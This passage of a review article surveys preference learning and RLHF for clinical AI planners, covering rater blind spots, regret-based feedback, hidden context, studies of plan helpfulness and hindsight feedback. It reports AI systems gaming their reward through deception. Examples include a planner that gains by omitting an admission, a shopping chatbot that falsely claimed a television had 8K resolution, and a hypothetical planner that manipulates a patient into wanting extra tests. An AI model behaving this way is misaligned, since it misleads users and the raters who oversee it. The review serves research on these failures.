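$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8.$$

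Every run with this summary gets 0.8, even if the planner never asked the question. A planner that admits it did not ask gets −1. Training therefore rewards the planner for leaving out the admission and gives it no reason to ask.

Lang and colleagues prove that such failures involve deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. They assume unlimited comparisons, a rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and no randomness in what the rater sees of a given run. The result applies when training favours a policy that is not truly the best but that the rater scores higher than the best one. In deceptive inflation, the trained policy leads the rater to overestimate its runs by more than the best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that the rater underestimates it less than the best policy. Neither requires intent. For chest pain, overjustification could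 be an extra blood test that makes the record look thorough. The proof covers both RLHF and DPO.

A developer who knows what the rater can see can correct for it only up to a point. In the back-pain example, a developer who knows the 90% figure can conclude only that 0.9 times one value plus 0.1 times the other equals 0.8. Values of 1 and −1 fit, but so do 0.7 and 1.7, and the second pair would make it better not to ask. Other comparisons may rule out the wrong answer. In four toy settings where ordinary RLHF missed the best policy, a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same idea, treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believes the AI did instead of what it actually did. To apply this to a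 real planner, developers would first have to find out what raters believe.

Showing raters more information is simpler. In a second version of their experiment, Liang and colleagues simulated the purchase and its result before asking for feedback. True utility then rose during training and ended above zero. The simulated result did not depend on the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot gained nothing by making a product sound better than it was. A hospital could do something similar with past cases whose outcomes it knows, but its records contain only the outcomes of what doctors actually did.

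### Judging by results or by decisions

Raters who learn the outcome may start judging the outcome instead of the decision. Suppose scans of 100 patients with a certain presentation find 5 torn aortas and come back clear for the other 95. A rater who sees each result might call the 95 clear scans a waste and the other 5 essential. Then 95 of the 100 labels would count against scanning, although finding the 5 torn aortas may well justify scanning all 100 patients.

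Whether people do judge this way is the subject of Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues also made, is that people compare the total reward collected during each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. For a clip $\sigma$,

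$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big],$$

where $V^*(s_t)$ is the value of acting as well as possible from situation $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the value of taking action $a_t$ first and then acting as well as possible. A clip with only optimal actions has zero regret, however it turns out.

A rater might compare two ten-minute extracts from the care of a man with a torn aorta. In one, the planner gives him pain relief and he feels better. In the other, it sends him for an uncomfortable scan that finds the tear. The first extract collects more reward within the ten minutes, but the second has less regret, so the reward and regret models of rater preferences rank them differently. The two models agree when both runs start from the same situation, continue to the end and involve no chance. They can differ on partial plans and on decisions whose outcomes depend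 on chance.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 online workers, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for collected reward and 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds roughly to giving each actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. Regret predicted the preferences better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. With enough labels, both led to near-optimal driving, so the choice of model mattered most when data was scarce.

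In theory the difference is larger. Suppose a safe treatment is worth 0, and a risky one has equal chances of success, worth some positive amount, and failure, worth −10. The risky treatment is the better choice only if success is worth more than 10. A rater who judges results and never makes a mistake always ranks success first, the safe treatment second and failure last. This ranking is the same whether success is worth 9 or 11, so we can't learn which treatment to choose from any number of these labels. We can learn it from the labels of a rater who judges by regret, because that rater prefers whichever decision was right at the time.

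Plan length causes a related problem. If raters judge by collected reward and only compare plans with the same number of steps, they will make the same choices whether each step carries a penalty of 1 or a bonus of 1, because either one changes both plans' totals by the same amount. A planner trained with the penalty would finish as soon as it could, while one trained with the bonus would keep ordering tests.

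Judging by regret avoids these gaps but requires the rater to recognise the best decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when the rater has less expertise. Even an expert may fail in a case of misleading chest pain. Developers have some influence over how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and interfaces that steer people towards a chosen way of comparing clips. For instance, a rater could see the full range of likely scan results for such patients instead of this man's result alone.

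### How much a comparison can reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) consider a rater who compares complete runs and makes mistakes at exactly the rates that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Under these ideal conditions, unlimited comparisons determine the reward closely enough to identify the best policy in that setting. Some features of the reward remain undetermined, but they don't change which policy is best. For example, the reward could give the planner a point for ordering a scan and take it away when the result arrives.

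The labels also don't determine the reward for events that never occur in the training setting, such as missing a torn aorta in a simulator where no patient has one. This gap is harmless only while the setting stays the same.

The result depends on the rater's mistakes because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the error rate shows how far apart two plans are. A rater who never makes mistakes reveals only which plan is better, which is why the perfect rater in the treatment example could not distinguish 9 from 11. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on this exact pattern of errors, and real raters are unlikely to follow it.

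Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that choice frequencies are a poor measure of importance. Almost everyone prefers correct health information to dangerous advice, and an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Both splits are close to 100-0, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two pairs similar score gaps. In practice the problem is worse, because most datasets contain only one label for each pair and the reward model has to estimate frequencies by pooling similar cases.

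Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only win-or-lose labels can always select the best model from those available. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, worth 100, and the other makes small improvements on two prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. Training does make such trades between prompts. In one of their DPO runs, the loss ended higher than it began on 27% of validation prompts even though the average loss fell.

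Suppose the planner can't recognise the emergencies and must handle everyone in P's style or everyone in Q's. The 60-40 split in routine cases gives Q a score about 0.41 higher than P's in each. For P to have the higher average score, raters would have to choose P in emergencies about 2,200 times for every time they chose Q (the exact odds are $1.5^{19}$). No set of human labels is that consistent, even if the raters see every outcome.

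As a remedy, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected amounts from five labellers on more than 25,000 pairs, and the labellers reported that giving an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than making a plain choice. Score gaps learned from the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than score gaps learned from choices. The comparison favours the method, which was trained on the same kind of answer it had to predict, but it does show that the amounts contain information that choices lack. A rater who knew that Q had missed a torn aorta could express how much that mattered, but one who did not know would still offer little for P.

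### Raters with different criteria

Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people, who may be judging different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or criterion. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each output by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of all pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

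Suppose 70% of raters judge chest-pain plans P and Q by burden and value P at 0 and Q at 1. The other 30% judge by safety and value P at 10 and Q at 0. P has the higher average value, 3 against 0.7, but Q wins 70% of comparisons and gets the higher score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as the best achievable average value divided by the average value achieved, which is about 4.3 here. The original example, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, is a chatbot for college applicants. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

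The order learned from pooled preferences matches the order of average values if raters' departures from the average behave like independent random noise of the same kind for every plan. Ordinary carelessness might come close to this, but a split between raters who put more weight on burden and raters who put more weight on safety does not, because it affects plans with a scan differently from plans without one.

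The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, and a model trained on both sets did so 25% of the time. They reduced the 25% rate to 13% with a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer and ranks answers by the bottom of the range. A similar rule for a clinical planner would avoid plans that a minority of raters consider dangerous. AMIE's labels came from clinicians, a default rule and Gemini, so they plausibly involve hidden context, though the tasks differed enough that a reward model could partly distinguish the sources.

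A single rater can produce the same distortion if some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) separates comparisons that are hard because the plans are nearly equal from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Both produce a near 50-50 split in choices, so the Bradley-Terry model treats both as a small gap in reward.

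In Xing's example, plan A is the best, B is second and C is worst. For instance, A might check for a torn aorta, B might be competent but skip that check, and C might be obviously careless. Suppose raters prefer A to both B and C by 55-45, because A's advantage is hard to see, but prefer B to C by 73-27. Every majority is correct, but the fitted scores are about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. This happens because B has a higher Borda count, winning 59% of its comparisons while A wins 55%. The order would be correct if raters compared A with B far more often than either with C, so the ranking depends partly on which pairs the developers chose.

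Xing also proves that comparison labels alone can't separate the true value of a plan from the rater's attention and default habits. Developers need other information, such as response times, known outcomes or a second check by raters with more time. Asking raters a different kind of question can supply some missing information. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal whether the values of different outputs tend to rise and fall together, and proposes asking raters to choose the best of three outputs.

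### Preferences or standards as the target

These results treat preferences as imperfect evidence of something else, and some researchers argue about what that should be. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target and proposes aligning AI systems with "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a clinical planner, the target would be something like the standards of a good emergency doctor.

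Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue that the labels used in RLHF are already data about a standard. Raters for InstructGPT judged whether an answer was good of its kind, based on how well it followed instructions. They did not report what they wanted for themselves, so on this view "preference" is a misleading name for the labels. The researchers also argue that preferences come from people's reasons and values, so a system that copies the preferences can miss the reasons behind them.

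The main alternative keeps preferences as the target but uses informed ones, meaning what people would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. The hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues is a practical approximation. This view handles the P and Q example easily, since raters who knew that Q had missed an emergency would object to it.

Its supporters also have a strong reply to the appeal to standards, which is that people write the standards, and the standards can be wrong or out of date. The natural way to test a clinical guideline is to ask whether well-informed patients would accept the results of following it. If a competent patient understands the risks and refuses the recommended operation, doctors normally respect the refusal. That practice is hard to justify if the final authority is the guideline rather than the patient's informed choice.

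The other side's best answer is that respecting a patient's refusal is itself a standard of the doctor's role, whatever a particular rater prefers. Information also doesn't settle every conflict. Tan, Carroll and colleagues point to people whose values change without any gain in knowledge, or whose wishes have adapted to bad conditions. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that we can't tell a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want by checking whether it satisfies their expressed preferences. For example, a planner could make an anxious patient want six more tests and then earn high ratings for ordering them.

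A third proposal, *Position* (2026), also doubts negotiated standards, warning that negotiation among people with harmful values could endorse those values. It recommends a minimum set of properties that a system must never violate, while allowing different preferences beyond that minimum. For example, a clinical system might be forbidden from treating a suspected heart attack without any check for a torn aorta, however many raters find the check tedious.

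A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 also supports adding up preferences. If individuals and a decision-maker all follow the axioms of expected utility, and the decision-maker shares every preference that the individuals all share, then the decision-maker must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Tan, Carroll and colleagues dispute the axioms. But even if we accept them, standard RLHF does not maximise that sum, because it ranks outputs by Borda count.

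The dispute makes little difference to most clinical decisions, because a good doctor's standards and an informed patient's wishes both favour finding the torn aorta. They can differ on how many clear scans are justified to find one tear. A developer who follows role standards would take that threshold from a professional body and ask raters to check plans against it. A developer who follows informed preferences would explain the risks to patients and ask them, and would have to accept that a 58-year-old and a 90-year-old with the same symptoms might need different plans.

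## Whether people prefer the plans that help them

Developers' labels are useful only if raters tend to pick the plan that serves the goal better, whether that goal is to meet professional standards or informed preferences. Researchers can check this by comparing which of two plans people choose with which one works better when people follow it. They can rarely measure how well a plan works in medicine, but they can with maths and trivia questions, which have known answers and take only a few minutes.

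### The Planorama experiment

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama to take both measurements. They collected 150 maths word problems and 150 trivia questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without a plan. For each question, a language model wrote two plans, typically of two or three steps, that listed what the user should work out without revealing any answers. For the question "Where was the first tsar born?", step one might be to find out who the first tsar was. The researchers asked the model for plans that differed in detail, length and strategy, and checked their quality by hand.

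The 126 users came from university courses and online forums. For each question, most of them first compared both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random. They worked through it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 runs.

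A plan counted as helpful if it led people to the right answer at the first attempt, and quickly. Raw averages could mislead here, because a plan might look good only because stronger users happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of a task together:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big).$$

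Here $\theta_j$ is the skill of user $j$, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of a question when the user follows plan $i$, and $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply success depends on skill. With $\gamma_i = 1$, a user of skill 1 succeeds 73% of the time at difficulty 0 and 50% of the time at difficulty 1. A similar equation models the time taken on correct answers. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the plan with the lower difficulty is more helpful. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

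### How well preferences predicted success

GPT-4o compared the plans as a judge and also followed each plan as an agent with similar tools. Six reward models, chosen for their high accuracy on a public benchmark, also scored every plan. The table shows how often each signal identified the plan that worked better, first for people and then for the agent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | People, maths | People, trivia | Agent, maths | Agent, trivia |
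|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52% | 56% | 55% | 49% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 56% | 53% | 54% |
| Six reward models | 51–60% | 51–53% | 39–43% | 35–43% |
| Success of the GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% | – | – |

Balepur and colleagues describe all the figures for people as near random. That is fair for the users' preferences, which were right on about 54% of the 300 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 60%. It seems too harsh for the agent's 63% on trivia, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 150 questions. On trivia, running a plan gave some information that reading it did not.

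Noise in the measure of helpfulness could explain part of the low agreement, since each plan had only about eight runs. If one plan truly works 80% of the time and another 60%, then with eight runs each, the better plan scores higher in 73% of cases, ties in 15% and scores lower in 12%. Even a perfect rater would agree with the measured result only about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Correcting for noise of this size raises the users' agreement from 54% to only about 56%.

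The correction would be larger if most pairs contained plans of nearly equal value, which the data don't rule out. The better plan in each pair led to higher accuracy, but sorting plans by their results would produce a gap like that even if the plans were identical.

A second test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on identifying the better plan. The site assigned plans at random, so users sometimes got the plan they had picked and sometimes the one they had rejected. If people knew what would help them, they should have done better with their own choice, but their accuracy and speed were mostly about the same either way. This also counts against the idea that majority preferences fail only because different plans suit different people.

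People can recognise a clearly bad plan. Some of the attention checks asked users to choose between a sound plan and a clearly incorrect one, and only seven users failed any of the checks. The finding concerns pairs in which both plans look reasonable, which are probably the pairs that matter most once a planner no longer makes obvious mistakes.

The last two columns matter more for an agent planner, because they cover cases where the agent, rather than the user, follows the plan. Users' preferences were no better at predicting what helped the agent, and the reward models did worse than guessing. On trivia, the models (the judge and the reward models together) preferred plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer, which may be part of the reason. A planner trained on those scores could learn to write plans that make the agent less successful.

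Balepur and colleagues also write that reward models predict preferences better than they predict helpfulness. This holds for all six reward models on trivia, where they matched users' preferences on 60% to 66% of questions, but for only two in maths.

### What the preferences followed

To find out what people were responding to, the researchers tested five features of the text: the number of steps, words per step, overlap with the wording of the question, variety of vocabulary, and readability. Together these explained 12% of the variation in users' preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained much more of the variation in the models' preferences (37% and 58%) and almost none of the variation in what helped users (0% and 5%). Noise in the measure of helpfulness would lower the figures for what helped users, but is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

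Users preferred shorter plans. Each extra step reduced a plan's lead among users by about 12 percentage points in maths and 8 in trivia. Users also favoured trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with repetitive wording, perhaps because these look well organised. The preference for short plans was partly justified, since shorter trivia plans did help people. These features leave most of the variation in preferences unexplained.

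The researchers then read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. One plan was to look for his "major films", and the other was to look for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but it led five of them to an irrelevant page and succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the first. In a basketball problem, most users chose the familiar method of adding up a player's points over all the games before dividing. That plan succeeded 30% of the time, while the less familiar plan of working out one game at a time always succeeded.

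Some of the flaws were impossible to see in advance. For a question about a New Zealand sports team, users preferred a plan that looked for everything in one search. When one user tried it, the search tool returned the wrong page. The rejected plan split the search in two and worked every time. More care would not have helped the raters unless they knew how the tool behaved.

Checking whether each step is correct would miss many of these problems too. In 100 failed runs on the least helpful plans, the person or agent usually failed by carrying out a valid step badly. For example, one user multiplied by six instead of seven after miscounting the letters in "Jessica".

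These plans were short, the questions had single answers, and a mistake had almost no consequences for the user. Clinical plans are longer and their flaws can take days to appear, which should make them harder to judge. But higher stakes might make raters more careful, and experts who have seen how similar plans turned out may predict better than students which plans will help. The judge and reward models also dated from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

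### Trust in a single plan

Outside an experiment, people often see one plan and decide whether to go ahead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 participants and an assistant built on GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote plans for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and about half of them could edit the plans first.

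Participants had "calibrated" trust if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the group, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust in tasks that began with correct plans, but only 3% to 27% did in tasks that began with flawed plans. Participants therefore trusted almost every plan, and the correlation between a plan's quality and their trust in it was 0.06.

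Letting people edit the plans did not solve this. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Editing raised the plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.4 on a five-point scale, and the task's success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing also lowered the average quality of the good plans from a perfect 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. If developers had used these edits as preference labels, marking each edited plan as better than the original, many of the pairs would have taught the planner to make a correct plan worse.

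A smaller study found that people did trust the better planner more. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 participants to judge plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. A conventional planning program was always right, while GPT-4o was right half the time. Before learning whether the plans worked, participants rated their trust in the program at 5.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o. People can follow a robot through a few rooms and check each move, which suggests that their judgement follows quality when a plan's consequences are easy to trace.

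In another version, participants could pick a step and have GPT-4o rewrite the plan from there. Trust afterwards averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 without rewriting. Participants correctly accepted or rejected 1.38 plans out of 2 with rewriting and 1.52 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The gap in trust is also partly an artefact, because participants who couldn't have the plan rewritten had just learned whether it was right, and half the time it was wrong. Within the rewriting version, trust rose only from 4.12 to 4.45. Rewriting may raise trust without improving judgement, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the evidence is weak.

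Later work on overseeing agents supports the same conclusion. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a programming agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

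Specific thinking exercises may help people judge plans better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans for writing tasks. Asking reviewers to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, but reviewers thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a key step changed. They misjudged what helped them review plans, much as Planorama's users misjudged which plans would help them.

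### Judging before the outcome is known

One explanation for these results is that people judge the plans too early. Someone comparing two plans has to predict what each will lead to, and the text may be their only evidence. Planorama fits this explanation but doesn't test it, because users never compared the plans again after seeing the results of both.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with a language model that always argued for the correct answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the true answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate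 adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, so talking to an adviser that was always wrong did not by itself teach them to distrust it.

An untrained planner has no particular tendency to exploit this weakness, but training can create one. Liang and colleagues, whose simulated shop appeared in the previous section, describe the mechanism with two quantities. In simplified notation, they are

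$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\left[U(s,z)\right], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\left[U(s,z)\right].$$

$s$ stands for the facts, such as a television's resolution, and $z$ for the customer's state of mind after talking to the chatbot. $U(s,z)$ is the benefit the customer can expect if the facts are $s$ and the customer acts on $z$. Foresight value averages $U$ over the customer's beliefs, $b$. Hindsight value averages it over the predictions of a separate simulator, $P_W$, which is not given the conversation. The chatbot can affect both values by influencing what the customer buys, but it can also affect foresight value by influencing what the customer believes the purchase will be worth.

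Suppose half of all televisions with no listed resolution have the 8K resolution a customer needs. Buying one is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. An honest chatbot leaves the customer 50% sure, so the foresight value is 0. A chatbot that claims the television has 8K, and leaves the customer 95% sure, raises the foresight value to $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$. The average hindsight value is 0 either way, so the chatbot gets no extra reward for the claim when purchases are rated in hindsight.

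In one of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860. A third cost \$1,010 and had no listed resolution. On their true-utility scale, an unsuitable purchase scores −1, and buying the \$1,860 model would score $1438/1860$, or 0.77, because a cheaper model was suitable. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the \$1,010 model and falsely claimed that it was known to have 8K.

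Training on immediate feedback with the PPO form of RLHF raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. No purchase can score below −1, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable. With DPO, satisfaction was 0.95 and true utility was −0.51. Satisfaction and true utility also diverged when the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on these preferences made the advice harmful, a worse result than in Planorama, where preferences were mostly uninformative.

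Liang and colleagues then tested an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to a version trained on immediate feedback, and the other half to a version trained on feedback that simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
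|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (keep-or-return choice) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no detectable correlation with true utility. The raters were real people, so the deception was not limited to simulated customers.

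However, the training labels came from a language model. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with the majority choice of 30 people in ten scenarios, and they matched every time. That is encouraging but still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. Shoppers also could not look up the hidden features, whereas a clinician rating a plan can check at least some of its claims.

### Showing raters simulated outcomes

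Hindsight feedback raised true utility in the shop from −0.71 to 0.18 with PPO, and from −0.51 to 0.18 with DPO. When Liang and colleagues replaced their 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, a poor simulator, true utility with PPO was still 0.12. Simulator errors unrelated to what the chatbot says don't reward it for misleading people. He and colleagues propose that agents could similarly simulate a plan first, so that users can inspect the result before deciding whether to step in.

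A clinical planner is a harder problem because it is rewarded for its actions as well as its words. For example, if no simulated patient has a torn aorta, skipping the scan always leads to a good outcome, so the planner is rewarded for skipping it no matter how honestly it describes its plan.

The rater also needs to see what would have happened under the alternative. In one failure in the shop, two dishwashers met a customer's requirement, one at \$950 and one at \$770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and the simulated outcome looked fine because it didn't include the cheaper machine. Similarly, a planner could order six tests when two would do, and a rater who saw only the patient's recovery would have no reason to object.

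How far ahead the simulation runs matters as well. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps changes the comparison between two runs by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to each later step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the bound is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.13 after forty. A few simulated days might be enough to reveal a missed aortic tear, but not a complication that develops over years.

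Researchers are already building patient simulators, but many models of patient records predict only what is likely to happen next. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (2026) distinguishes these from models that take an intervention as an input, as a decision tool must. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) defines such a simulator for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It takes the patient's current state and a possible treatment, and returns probabilities for the next state and for clinical outcomes. A rater could then see how the same patient might fare under both plans.

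Even so, the simulated difference between two plans may not be caused by the plans, because a simulator fitted to medical records reproduces the records' biases and gaps. If doctors scan only the patients who look most ill, and 20% of those die compared with 1% of the others, the simulator could predict that scanning raises the risk of death from 1% to 20%. A rater who believed this would choose the plan without the scan. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns of this selection bias and of incomplete records of what doctors did, and advises treating simulated comparisons as material for clinical review rather than as validated recommendations. Missed diagnoses cause a related problem. If a man dies of an undetected aortic tear and his record says heart attack, the simulator is trained on the wrong cause of death.

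Simulating tests should be easier than simulating treatments. *EHRWorld* (2026) handles them separately, so that a test returns a result, while a treatment enters the patient's history and can affect what happens later. A scan doesn't change whether the man's aorta was torn when he arrived. If a later operation or autopsy confirmed the tear, developers could use his case to show raters which of two diagnostic plans would have included a test for it, without predicting whether he would have survived.

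## Whether clinicians' preferences track clinical accuracy

Planorama's users and the shoppers had no special knowledge of what they were judging. A doctor who compares two plans for the man with chest pain has treated similar patients and learned how some of them fared, so expert labels might close much of the gap between what raters prefer and what works. There is fairly good evidence that experts catch errors that lay people miss, but much less that they can pick the more accurate of two reasonable plans, which a useful preference label requires.

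### Lay and physician ratings of medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions and doctors' answers from an online health platform and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy. Then 96 lay participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Rated valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Completeness (1 to 5) | Would follow it (1 to 5) |
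|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

The lay ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. Participants called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as to follow a doctor's answer.

The physicians were also an imperfect reference. Those who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them much less accurate than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians, who didn't know, rated the two sources about the same. The groups contained different people, so some of the gap could come from differences in how strictly they rated. But three of the four physicians who originally sorted the answers were in the informed group, so some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been more accurate than their label suggests.

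An experiment on diagnosing skin conditions gives clearer evidence that expertise helps. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI diagnosis tool with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The results given here come from *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. Explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, so practice seems to matter as well as knowledge.

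Several other comparisons are less informative than they appear. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts gave physicians' answers 5 out of 5 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them between 2.1 and 2.5 for trust, comprehension and emotional tone. The two groups rated different qualities, and an accurate answer can be hard to understand. The expert scores also did not vary, which suggests that the experts treated the physicians' answers as the standard.

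Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, found that lay people were more satisfied with AI replies than with clinicians' replies, rating them 3.96 and 3.05 respectively on a five-point scale. The AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' replies 254, and the researchers suggest that extreme brevity lowered satisfaction with the clinicians' replies. They also report that satisfaction did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of quality. For example, satisfaction with AI replies was highest in cardiology, while clinicians rated quality highest in endocrinology. But satisfaction was 4.09 in cardiology and 4.00 in endocrinology, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure.

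*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) compared ratings of the same answers by ten lay people and five physicians. The lay people rated every model favourably, with little difference between models. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be due to chance.

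*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients, clinicians and third parties all tended to rate language models' replies as at least as empathetic as physicians' replies. The pooled difference was about one standard deviation. Using doctors as raters therefore doesn't remove the appeal of a warm reply, although doctors are better placed to notice when it is wrong.

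### How clinicians choose between answers

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous language models and choose the better answer. It collected 1,571 preferences, 153 of them with a written reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth accuracy. A clinician who thinks both answers are accurate has to choose on other grounds, so these figures don't show that the clinicians cared less about accuracy.

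*The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) reports a test of the Aloe medical models in which 49 evaluators gave 695 preferences between answers to medical questions from Reddit. The developers concluded that the questions were easy for all the models and that the choices depended on the doctors' personal preference. Training on such labels would teach a model the doctors' taste, which is harmless only if that taste has no effect on care.

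Formatting also influenced the choices in MedArena. Wu and colleagues added features of the text to the Bradley-Terry model and found a coefficient of 0.63 for bold text. An answer whose share of the bold text was one standard deviation higher therefore had nearly twice the odds of winning ($e^{0.63} \approx 1.9$). Lists lowered the odds by about a third. Some of the bold-text effect may reflect content, since a well-organised answer may also use more bold text.

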